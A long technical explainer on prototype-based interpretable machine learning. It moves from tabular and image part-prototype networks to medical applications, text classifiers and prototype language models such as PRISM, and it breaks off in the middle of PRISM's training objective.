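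The clustering doesn't need labels, so classification takes an extra step. Kim, Rudin and Shah gave each example's mixture weights to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes with a boundary. The prototypes explain the inputs to the classifier, but the support vector machine makes the decision. With 70 images of each digit, this reached 77% accuracy, about the same as a mixture model without prototypes achieved on the full dataset. This accuracy is far below the nearest-neighbour results, although the clustering used much less data and no labels. Alternatively, each example can take the label of its cluster's prototype, which is closer to the nearest-prototype rule.

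### Classifying rows of a table

A few prototypes are often enough for small tabular datasets. Bien and Tibshirani ran ProtoSelect on six public datasets, training on two thirds of each. The table shows their results with straight-line distance.

| Dataset | Error with all training records | Training records | Error with ProtoSelect | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 28.9% | 512 | 24.2% | 12 |
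| Glass | 38.0% | 143 | 36.6% | 34 |
| Heart | 21.1% | 180 | 21.1% | 6 |
| Liver | 41.7% | 230 | 41.7% | 16 |
| Vowel | 2.8% | 352 | 2.8% | 352 |
| Wine | 3.4% | 119 | 11.9% | 4 |

On the heart data, using six patients as prototypes worked as well as using all 180. On the vowel data, the radius chosen by cross-validation was so small that every record became a prototype. The choice of distance had a large effect. Adding up the absolute differences between two records in each column reduced the heart error to 13.3% with four prototypes, but raised the glass error to 47.9%. The test sets were small, so the change on the heart data amounts to about seven patients.

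These figures compare prototypes only with the nearest-neighbour rule, which is a weak baseline for tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) identifies gradient-boosted decision trees as the state of the art for such data. These models add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Bien and Tibshirani also tested ProtoSelect against a support vector machine on 1,708 protein sequences, and both had an error of 1.76%. But only 45 of the proteins belonged to the family in question, so a rule that always answered "no" would have had an error of 2.6%. ProtoSelect also needed about 870 prototypes.

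A more recent method, PivotTree, arranges the examples in a decision tree. *Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (Cascione, Setzu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the iris dataset, which has three kinds of flower. If a flower's similarity to the first prototype is above 0.89, the tree labels it Versicolor. If not, but its similarity to the second prototype is above 0.85, the tree labels it Virginica. It labels all other flowers Setosa, so that kind needs no prototype.

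A similarity of 0.89 can be hard to interpret, so Cascione and colleagues also offer a split based only on which of two prototypes is closer. They report that PivotTree and its variants were competitive with the best interpretable models on 45 datasets, including tables, text, images and time series, while using few prototypes. This supports choosing PivotTree over other readable models, but it doesn't show that PivotTree matches boosted trees on tables. They also combine many PivotTrees into forests to improve accuracy, but this gives a reader many more comparisons to follow.

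Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that a person can recognise a photograph at a glance but must read a table row with 500 columns one value at a time, so even a single prototype can be too much to take in. They recommend prototypes made of a few related columns, much like the important features in the Bayesian Case Model, but say that nobody has yet successfully adapted this approach from images to tables. *XNNTab* cites ProtoGate, a neural network that classifies rows by their similarity to class prototypes, and *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) applies prototype parts to medical records.

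### Inputs unlike every prototype

These classifiers usually don't use criticisms. MMD-critic's test on the digits used only its prototypes, and if an analyst added labelled criticisms, the classifier would treat them as more prototypes. It therefore has no record of what its prototypes represent badly.

This matters because the nearest-prototype rule always assigns a class. In the dog-ear example, the rule would classify a rabbit with 12 cm ears as a spaniel, since the closest prototype is only 2 cm away. It would also classify an animal with 40 cm ears as a spaniel, although the closest prototype is 26 cm away.

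A simple safeguard is to refuse to classify an input that is too far from every prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest using this distance as a warning that a prediction is a guess. Cascione and colleagues describe an earlier tree of prototypes that rejects an input that differs enough from all of them or resembles many different ones. Such a rule would reject the animal with 40 cm ears but not the rabbit, which is close to a spaniel on the only feature the model uses.

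The limit can also reject valid inputs. If the classifier rejected every dog more than 1.5 cm from a prototype, then with λ = 1.5 it would reject the 10 cm spaniel, which it currently labels correctly. Criticisms are not part of the classifier, but the share of them that a limit rejects shows how many unusual but valid inputs it would reject. If costumed spaniels, for example, are as far from the prototypes as a photograph of a cat, no limit can accept the spaniels and reject the cat. The solution is then to add a costumed spaniel to the prototypes or change the distance measure.

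### From selected to learned prototypes

Prototypes can classify better if they don't have to be real examples. Learning vector quantization, developed by Teuvo Kohonen, starts with a few labelled prototypes and moves them during training. In its simplest form, it takes one training example at a time and finds the closest prototype. If their labels match, the prototype moves a small step towards the example, and otherwise it moves away. Suppose the step is 10% of the distance between them and the closest prototype is a spaniel with 14 cm ears. A training example with 10 cm ears would move the prototype's ear length to 13.6 cm if it were a spaniel, or to 14.4 cm if it were a terrier.

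This method had a lower error than ProtoSelect with straight-line distance on four of Bien and Tibshirani's six tables. On the vowel data, its error was 24.4%, much higher than ProtoSelect's. The result is still a nearest-prototype classifier, but its prototypes may not match any real dog. An average ear length is easy enough to understand, but in Bien and Tibshirani's example, where each data point is an English word, a weighted mixture of hundreds of words would tell a reader very little.

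*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that learns both the prototypes and the space in which it compares them. The network includes an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder turns the list back into an image. For MNIST digits, the list has 40 numbers, and the network stores 15 prototypes as lists of the same length. It computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype, multiplies these distances by learned weights to get a score for every digit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoder can also turn each prototype into a picture.

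Training minimises a sum of four terms:

- The classification error makes the predictions accurate.
- The reconstruction error makes the decoded images resemble the originals.
- The average squared distance from each prototype to its closest training example keeps the prototypes realistic.
- The average squared distance from each training example to its closest prototype spreads the prototypes over the data.

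When Li and colleagues left out the third term on a set of car images, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real pictures. When they left out the fourth, some prototypes were nearly the same. The full network was almost as accurate as an ordinary one. It scored 99.22% on MNIST, compared with 99.23% for the ordinary network, and 93.5% on the cars, compared with 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154.

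The learned weights make this network harder to read than a nearest-prototype classifier. Most of the important weights are negative, so a large distance from the prototype of a 6 counts heavily against the label 6. The network labels an image a 6 partly because it resembles the prototype of a 6, but largely because it is far from the prototypes of all the other digits.

One of the 15 prototypes decodes to an image of a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for the digit 2, −4.82 for 7 and −4.14 for 8. If an image moves one unit of squared distance closer to this prototype, the score for 2 rises by 2.69 and the score for 7 by 4.82. Resembling this 2 is therefore stronger evidence for a 7 than for a 2. Li and colleagues plausibly interpret the prototype as shared by the three digits, and note that it would look like a 7 without its tail. But someone who saw only the picture would wrongly take resemblance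 to it as evidence mainly for a 2.

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) investigates this problem by training a network with several layers of prototypes to separate zeros from other digits. It then copies the four prototypes of the last layer into a simpler network like Li and colleagues' and keeps them fixed while the rest is trained. The simpler network was 99.83% accurate. One of its prototypes decoded to a clear 0, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros. Yet when the paper converted that prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "others", the class for every digit except 0.

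The network still labelled all 12 zeros correctly, because the other prototypes also affect the scores. The 66% describes only one prototype's weights, but it shows that a viewer can't tell from a decoded picture which class a prototype supports. This mismatch can't occur in a nearest-prototype classifier, where each prototype counts only for the class on its label.

In another experiment in the same paper, which used all ten digits, the prototypes were random lists of numbers that stayed fixed during training. The network still reached comparable accuracy, and these prototypes also decoded to sharp digits. The encoder and decoder had evidently learned to arrange the digits around whatever points they were given, so a convincing picture is weak evidence that the prototype itself captured something about the data.

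A real example can also be investigated in ways that a decoded picture can't. A doctor can look up a real patient's history, check the diagnosis and ask whether the scan was faulty. A decoded scan doesn't come from a patient, and its details depend on the decoder. For example, Li and colleagues found that their car prototypes all had the same average colour, and took this as a sign that the network ignores colour when judging a car's angle. But a point midway between the encodings of red and blue cars might also decode to an average colour, even if the network used colour. The later image network ProtoPNet avoids decoding by replacing each learned prototype with the embedding of a part of a real training image.

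## How do image networks classify by comparing parts with prototypes?

ProtoPNet classifies an image by measuring how closely its parts match learned prototypes of each class. Each prototype stands for a part, such as a head or a wing, rather than a whole image as in an earlier network by Li and colleagues. That network used a decoder, which did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed ProtoPNet to work without one.

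### One prediction, step by step

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011. The backbone turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 regions, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers for each region. The network also stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, as lists of the same length. It computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every region, which makes 98,000 distances per picture, and converts each one into a similarity score:

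log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. With ε = 0.0001, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 give scores of about 2.40, 0.69 and 0.10, and an exact match gives 9.21. Close matches therefore count for much more than loose ones. A tenfold reduction in squared distance adds 0.60 to the score when it starts from 10 and 1.70 when it starts from 1.

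For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score among the 49 regions, regardless of where that region is in the picture. For each class, the last layer then multiplies these scores by that class's weights and adds the results. Suppose a small network has two prototypes for spaniels and two for terriers, and each prototype counts only towards its own breed, with a weight of 1. The table shows how it might classify one photograph.

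| Prototype | Smallest squared distance to any region | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel's ear | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Spaniel's muzzle | 1 | 0.69 |
| Terrier's ear | 1 | 0.69 |
| Terrier's muzzle | 10 | 0.10 |

The total is 3.09 for the spaniel and 0.79 for the terrier. The softmax function, which turns such totals into probabilities, gives the spaniel 91%.

The explanation shows viewers the same scores, next to pictures of the prototypes and the regions that matched them. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype of the wing. To show where a match lies, they enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. The rectangle is only a rough guide, because a region's features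 can depend on pixels well outside it.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns.

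### Training

Training has three stages, which can be repeated. In the first, Chen and colleagues fix the weights of the last layer at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. They then adjust the backbone and the prototypes to minimise

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any region of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the images. Minimising it gives each image at least one region close to a prototype of the right class. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, calculated with prototypes of the wrong classes, so minimising it pushes images away from those prototypes. If the photograph in the table shows a spaniel, its term is 0.1 in the cluster cost and −1 in the separation cost.

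The separation cost favours parts that distinguish a class. If a spaniel prototype matched grass, photographs of terriers on lawns would be close to it and the cost would rise. But if only the spaniels stood on grass, neither cost would discourage that prototype. The training images are labelled only with species or breed, so the network has no direct information about which regions belong to the animal.

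The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest region in any training image of its class. Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. The required lead is 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. Since the logarithm is never below log 2, a network with ten prototypes per class needs a lead of at least 13.9, even if its prototypes hardly move. The dog network has two per class and needs a lead of at least 2.77, but its lead is 2.30. The theorem therefore does not cover close decisions, and researchers have to measure accuracy again after projection.

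Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that a later network, ProtoPFormer, omits projection because it reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues object that a prototype without projection is just a list of numbers, and that even the closest training patch may be very far from it. Showing that patch as the prototype would then misrepresent what the network compares with parts of the image.

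The third stage refits only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a spaniel because it has no terrier's muzzle". But Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, could not get enough of these weights down to zero and had to start them at zero instead. Even then, refitting on the bird photographs left about one negative weight for every four positive ones.

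Some prototypes match the background. Chen and colleagues remove prototypes whose closest training patches come from several classes, since such prototypes usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on the birds, it removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. The drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance. The remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before, which suggests that the rule leaves many background prototypes in place.

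### Fewer comparisons and shared prototypes

A complete ProtoPNet explanation would be long. Schlinge and colleagues found that, on average, 1,348 out of 2,000 prototypes per bird photograph had a similarity of more than a tenth of the highest one, but explanations usually display three or four. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the displayed prototypes often account for less than half of the final score, and recommends printing this share on every explanation.

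ProtoTree reduces the number of comparisons by replacing the weighted sum with a decision tree that checks the image for one prototype at each branch. Turbé and colleagues list a version for the birds with 202 prototypes. If that tree were balanced, classifying an image would take only about eight checks. The path is short enough to read, but it may consist largely of parts that the bird lacks, the kind of negative reasoning that ProtoPNet's last stage is meant to remove. An error near the top of the tree can also rule out the right species, whereas a wrong match in ProtoPNet changes only one term of a sum.

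In ProtoPNet, each prototype belongs to one class, so if forty species have a yellow breast, the network may learn forty similar prototypes. The earlier ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, whereas ProtoPool learns to share them between classes during training, as Schlinge and colleagues describe. Each class in ProtoPool has a fixed number of slots, and each slot starts as a set of weights over all the prototypes. During training, the weights gradually concentrate on a single prototype, which other classes can also use. A penalty makes it less likely that two slots in the same class end up with the same prototype.

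ProtoPool also changes the score to the highest similarity in the grid minus the average similarity. A prototype of plain sky that scores 2.4 in all 49 regions would get a new score of zero, while one that scores 2.4 in one region and 0.1 in the others would get 2.25. The change should favour small, distinct parts over backgrounds, yet ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background more than those of the other two designs that Schlinge and colleagues tested on the birds. They point out that many species share the same backgrounds, which makes these well suited to shared prototypes. Sharing worked better for classifying car models, where ProtoPool with 201 prototypes was about as accurate as ProtoPNet with 1,960.

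### Parts as people see them

A network may group patches in ways that make no sense to a person, such as putting white feathers together with snow. PIP-Net tries to prevent this during training. It makes two versions of each photograph by changing the colour and position, and one term of the training loss rewards the network for assigning both versions of a patch to the same prototype. The network could satisfy this term by assigning every patch to one prototype, so a second term makes sure that every prototype appears in each batch of images.

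PIP-Net uses each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype, so it stores no separate prototypes and needs no projection. A softmax across the channels pushes each patch to belong mainly to one of them. The last layer has no negative weights, and training drives many of its weights to zero. In the tests by Schlinge and colleagues on the bird photographs, PIP-Net began with 2,048 prototypes and ended with 858. On average, 68 of those passed the one-tenth threshold in each photograph.

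The method assumes that a person would still see the same thing in a patch after the alterations. This is reasonable for small changes, but strong colour changes could teach the network to ignore plumage colours that distinguish species. Matching two versions of one patch also gives only indirect guidance about which patches from different birds belong together.

ProtoViT addresses another weakness, the rigid shape of the patches. A rectangle around a curved tail also contains some sky and part of the back, so a viewer can't tell which of them matters. Ma and colleagues build each prototype from up to four small pieces that can move relative to one another. ProtoViT's backbone is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and exchanges information between them. ProtoViT finds the piece and the square with the highest cosine similarity, removes both, and repeats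 the search among the squares that touch the last one, so the matched squares can follow the curve of a tail.

A further penalty makes the pieces of a prototype resemble each other, and the network drops pieces that don't fit. It scales up the remaining scores so that prototypes with fewer pieces aren't at a disadvantage. For example, if three pieces remain with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their sum of 2.4 becomes 3.2. ProtoViT keeps the projection step, and each displayed square is the one whose embedding the network stores. However, Turbé and colleagues found that a single ProtoViT prototype often matched different body parts in different pictures of computer-generated birds.

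### Prototypes on frozen foundation models

The designs described so far retrain the backbone for each task. Some recent ones use a vision foundation model as the backbone and keep it frozen, so its weights don't change. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a vast, varied collection of images. One example is DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. ProtoFM, by Turbé and colleagues, adds a small network with about 1.3 million trainable parameters to the frozen backbone. To classify the birds, it uses 74 prototypes in total and about six per prediction.

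ProtoFM does not use projection. Turbé and colleagues justify this by arguing that a single training patch fits neither of the psychologists' accounts of concepts, which rely on many remembered examples or on a summary. They display several close patches for each prototype and train the network to assign every patch firmly to one prototype. This training should keep patches near the prototypes, which partly answers the objection of Ma and colleagues. It does not make any displayed patch identical to the prototype, so the distance between them is still worth reporting.

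*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns prototypes without class labels. For each image, it selects the 16 of its 1,024 prototypes that best match the features across the picture, then assigns every location to exactly one of them. A prototype might stand for wheels in general, so DisParQ also records a code for how this particular wheel differs from the prototype. A small transformer then predicts DINOv2's summary of the whole image from only the selected prototypes, their locations and these codes. A linear classifier uses the predicted summary to classify the image.

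Without the codes, accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points, so a list of parts alone leaves out much of what the classifier needs. The decoder makes DisParQ harder to follow than ProtoPNet, because the class score is no longer a weighted sum of similarities. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove one part from the description, run the decoder again and measure how far the class score falls. This tests the part's effect directly, but a person can't work out the result from the list of parts.

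### Prototypes that repeat one another

ProtoPNet's cluster cost requires only one region of an image to be close to one prototype of its class, so it allows all ten prototypes of a species to match the wing. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a case in which six of the ten match the wing, with nearly identical patterns. These six matches look like separate pieces of evidence but may together provide little more evidence than one match would.

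Their network, DAPL, published in September 2026, passes the backbone's features through ten attention heads. Each head combines information from across the image in its own way. Every species has ten prototypes, one for each head, and the network compares each prototype only with its own head's output. An extra training term pushes the prototypes of different heads apart. Another uses bird outlines to penalise prototypes that respond mostly to the background.

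Lin and Wright measure the result with two scores, based on 15 body parts marked in the bird photographs. Coverage is the harmonic mean of the share of prototypes that fall on a marked part and the share of parts that have a prototype. If six of ten prototypes fall on parts, but only on three of the 15, the shares are 0.6 and 0.2, and coverage is 0.30, closer to the lower share. Diversity is 1 minus the average of two quantities: how much the prototypes on the same part overlap, and how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. All the networks in the table use DenseNet-161 as the backbone.

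| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPL with the background penalty | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |
| DAPL without the background penalty | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |

PixPNet, which ties its prototypes more closely to particular pixels, has the highest diversity but the lowest coverage. Its prototypes are spread well over the parts they reach, but too many of them miss the marked parts or leave some out. DAPL scores well on both measures and is the most accurate of the five.

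The table only partly supports Lin and Wright's view that the improvement comes from the network's structure. The attention heads and the training term that separates them raise diversity by 0.125 over ProtoPNet. The background penalty adds another 0.150, but it needs outlines of the birds, which ProtoPNet does not use. Almost all of the gain in accuracy, however, comes from the heads and their training term. Some background also seems to help, since accuracy was highest, at 82.02%, when the penalty allowed prototypes to include a moderate amount.

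### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 depends heavily on whether researchers first crop each photograph to the bird. With DenseNet-161, Chen and colleagues report 80.1% for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs and 75.7% on full ones. Lin and Wright report 76.13% for ProtoPNet, which is close to the full-photograph result, so their 81.69% for DAPL is probably for full photographs too. They don't include an ordinary DenseNet-161 in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether DAPL's prototypes reduce accuracy.

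The next table compares prototype networks on cropped photographs with ordinary networks that have the same backbone.

| Prototype network | Backbone | With prototypes | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |
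| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS | 85.8% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's accuracy ranges from 2.9 percentage points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below. Chen and colleagues raised it to 84.8% by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. The combined model is still a weighted sum of similarities, but it has three times as many prototypes to read.

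The first prototype designs did not transfer well to vision transformers. *ProtoPFormer* (2022) reports 79.5% accuracy for ProtoPNet on DeiT-Small, almost five points below the plain transformer. ProtoViT appears to score about one point above the plain transformer. However, Ma and colleagues took the plain transformers' figures from the ProtoPFormer paper instead of retraining the models, so differences in training or image preparation may explain some of the gain.

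Pardyl and colleagues provide the best comparison for frozen foundation models. A linear classifier reached 90.4% on DINOv2's own summary of each photograph and 89.4% on DisParQ's reconstruction of it. With the same backbone, PIP-Net reached 88.9% and ProtoQuant, another recent prototype network, reached 84.9%. ProtoFM scored 86.3%, compared with 89.6% for a linear classifier on DINOv2, but Turbé and colleagues took the second figure from DINOv2's original publication. On current evidence, a network can describe birds through prototypes and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. However, DisParQ, which had the smallest loss, doesn't determine the class by a simple sum over its prototypes.

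The backbone and training can affect accuracy more than the prototype design does. PIP-Net scored 88.9% with DINOv2 but 74.0% when Schlinge and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50 on cropped photographs. In the same test, ProtoPNet scored 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%. Their order is reversed in the list that Turbé and colleagues compiled from separate papers, where ProtoPool has 85.5% and ProtoPNet 79.2%. Those papers used different backbones, so the list is weak evidence about which prototype design is better. The order Schlinge and colleagues found isn't final either, because they used one training set-up for all three networks and expected it to lower their accuracy.

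Birds also suit this kind of network because nearly every photograph shows a head, a wing and a tail that can be matched with prototypes. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, argue that prototype patches explain less on CIFAR-10, where the parts of an input often have no clear counterpart in the prototypes. Their network retrieves whole training images instead. With settings that favour good explanations, it averaged 87.62% accuracy over five datasets. Looser settings raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 97.37% but made the explanations somewhat worse.

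### Use in medicine

Doctors often compare a new scan with typical cases, so medical imaging seems a natural use for part-prototype networks. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging, up to November 2026, and examines 101 of them closely. Only 26 of the 101 explain their predictions by showing parts or cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations match what the model computes.

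Of the 22 studies on classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, 17 give explanations. Nine of the 52 studies on other tasks do so, and none of the 27 on segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a tumour. In segmentation, a prototype is often the average embedding of a few labelled examples, and the network compares each point of a new scan with it. This reduces the number of scans that experts have to label by hand, which is expensive, but a doctor sees the finished outline and not the prototype. The word "prototype" in a medical paper's title is therefore weak evidence that the model gives explanations.

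Le and colleagues selected classification and segmentation studies for their new methods and left out most of the work that applies an existing design to a new organ or dataset, so these proportions don't describe routine practice. The full collection includes 234 classification studies, many of which may use ProtoPNet or PIP-Net with little change.

Frozen backbones could make such networks easier to build in medicine, where specialised foundation models already exist. Turbé and colleagues combined ProtoFM with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia. The chance that a scan with pneumonia scored higher than one without was 86.1% for ProtoFM and 88.4% for a linear classifier on the same backbone, a larger drop than DisParQ's on birds.

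MEDIC, described in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, adapts ProtoPNet from images to tables of patient records. It divides each measurement into three ranges with learned limits, selects small groups of features as the "parts", and compares their embeddings with prototypes. As in ProtoPNet, training ends by replacing each prototype with a part of a real record and refitting the final layer. One prototype for cirrhosis, a liver disease, combines a bilirubin level between 0.79 and 3.43 mg/dL with no enlarged liver and no spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin. Some of the learned limits are close to those doctors use. For albumin, a blood protein, the network learned a limit of 3.7 g/dL, and the clinical lower limit is 3.5 g/dL.

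The paper scores models by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is low if a model does badly on either sick or healthy patients. On cirrhosis, MEDIC scored 0.689 and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, scored 0.684. On diabetes, MEDIC scored 0.737 and XGBoost 0.745. On kidney disease, MEDIC tied with two other models at a perfect 1. The cirrhosis data cover only 312 patients and the diabetes data 768, so these gaps are too small to rank the models, but MEDIC is clearly not far behind.

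MEDIC's explanations are less convincing. In the paper's example, MEDIC predicted that a patient with cirrhosis would die. The patient had an enlarged liver, yet all five of the closest prototypes specify that the liver is not enlarged. The second closest, with a similarity of 0.846, has four conditions, and the patient meets only one of them. MEDIC compares embeddings rather than the conditions themselves, so the closest prototypes can misdescribe the patient.

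## Can language models and learned agents be built on prototypes?

Researchers have built text classifiers, language models and game-playing agents on prototypes, usually by changing only the last step of an existing network. The backbone still turns a text or a situation into an embedding. The prototypes can therefore show how the network gets from the embedding to an answer, but not how it computed the embedding.

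### Text classifiers

In an early design, *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), each prototype stands for a whole text. Proto-lm adds a layer of prototypes on top of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and BART. It takes a learned weighted average of the embeddings of a text's words and compares it with up to several hundred prototypes for each class. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the class scores. Proto-lm shows the reader the training text closest to each prototype but, unlike ProtoPNet, does not move the prototype to match it.

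Proto-lm, with the larger RoBERTa model as its backbone, correctly classified 95.8% of the film reviews in IMDb, a standard test set, as positive or negative, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Across all tasks and backbones, Proto-lm scored between 0.9 percentage points below the ordinary model and 6.1 above it. Xie and colleagues took most of the ordinary models' scores from earlier publications but tuned Proto-lm for each task, so the largest gains may come from tuning.

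A prototype for a whole text is too coarse for a review that praises the acting but complains about the plot. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) therefore matches each prototype with a short span of the text. It cuts the text into pieces of a few words and measures how similar each piece is to the prototype. A small network uses these similarities to estimate the centre and width of the most relevant span. ProtoLens then embeds the span, compares it with the prototype, and passes the similarities for all the prototypes to a logistic regression, which weights and adds them.

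During training, ProtoLens repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of the three most similar sentences in a pool of typical training sentences. Each prototype is therefore close to a few real sentences but may not match any of them exactly. The table shows the three prototypes most similar to one film review, which ProtoLens correctly labelled positive. We calculated each contribution by multiplying the published similarity by the published weight.

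| What the prototype stands for | Similarity to the matched span | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entertaining film | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| Humour | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |
| Good acting | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |

The spans make it easier to spot a doubtful match. In a negative review, a prototype for frustration matched the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" with a similarity of 0.676, but an enthusiastic viewer could have written the same words. ProtoLens extracts a span for every prototype from every text, so even a review that never mentions acting gets an "acting" span. Only a low similarity can keep that span from affecting the result.

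ProtoLens scored 90.3% on IMDb, compared with 84.6% for its backbone, MPNet, without prototypes. But a classifier that only counts words scored 87.7%, which suggests that the MPNet baseline was weak. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, even the smaller ordinary BERT scored 91.3%. Using ProtoLens probably reduces accuracy slightly on this task, although Wei and Zhu report that it beat every baseline they tried on all seven datasets.

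*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) uses similar prototypes for post-hoc explanation. Its method, ProtoSurE, trains a small prototype classifier to imitate the labels that a large language model gives to texts, so it needs no correct labels. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of sentence embeddings and move during training. The reader sees each prototype as the training sentence nearest to it.

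ProtoSurE explains the label "positive" for a hotel review by splitting the review into sentences and comparing them with prototypes. In the published example, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype, whose weight is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive score totals 2.02, compared with 0.45 for the negative class.

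ProtoSurE gave the same label as the language model for 89.6% of texts on average. Agreement ranged from 70.2% for one model on encyclopaedia entries to 98.6% for another on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE could match a model's labels for different reasons, so Wei and colleagues also deleted the sentences it ranked as most important and measured how far the language model's confidence fell. For the open models, the fall averaged 0.192, compared with 0.138 for the best rival method. For GPT-4o-mini, it was only 0.005, compared with 0.004 for the best rival, so none of the methods found sentences that had much effect on that model's confidence.

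### Predicting the next word from prototypes

A classifier chooses among a few labels, but a language model that writes text chooses each token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. In an ordinary language model, the backbone turns the preceding text into a list of numbers z, called the final hidden state. A matrix W then turns z into a score for every token.

A language model that copied ProtoPNet's design directly would need a weight for every pair of prototype and token. In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate that 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens would require 100 million weights. With 16,384 prototypes, the number would exceed 800 million, more than half the size of a 1.6-billion-parameter model. In small experiments, this design also took up to three times as long to train to the same quality.

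Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, avoid this cost in the current version of PRISM by giving each prototype the same length as z, so that the existing matrix W can turn prototypes into token scores too. At the largest size, the prototypes add only 26 million parameters, or 1.7%. PRISM first measures the cosine similarity between z and every prototype pᵢ, replaces negative values with zero, and keeps only the k largest. These are the activations aᵢ. It then rebuilds the hidden state from the active prototypes and calculates what they leave out, the residual r:

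ẑ = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ, r = z − ẑ.

Since multiplication by W can be carried out term by term, the token scores split into one contribution from each prototype and one from the residual:

Wz = Σᵢ aᵢWpᵢ + Wr.

Suppose z is (3, 4) and the active prototypes are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their similarities to z are 0.6 and 0.8, so ẑ is (2.4, 3.2) and the residual is (0.6, 0.8). If W has the weights (1, 0.5) for the token "help" and (−0.5, 1) for "bit", the scores split as follows.

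| Source of the score | "help" | "bit" |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Second prototype | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Prototype activations in PRISM are never negative, but a prototype can still lower a token's score if W gives that prototype and token a negative weight. The first prototype lowers the score of "bit" in this way.

The totals equal those an ordinary model would calculate from the same z, whatever the prototypes are, because the residual makes up the difference. The exact sum is therefore no evidence of a good explanation, as with the image classifier weights that Tan, Zhou and Chen split into prototypes. The quality of the explanation depends on what the prototypes represent and how little they leave to the residual.

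### How PRISM learns its prototypes

PRISM trains the backbone and the prototypes together. One term of the training loss rewards correct next-token predictions, and another penalises the squared length of the residual. Two clustering terms connect the prototypes with real text:

R₁ = −(1/K) Σᵢ maxₜ aₜᵢ, R₂ = −(1/n) Σₜ maxᵢ aₜᵢ.

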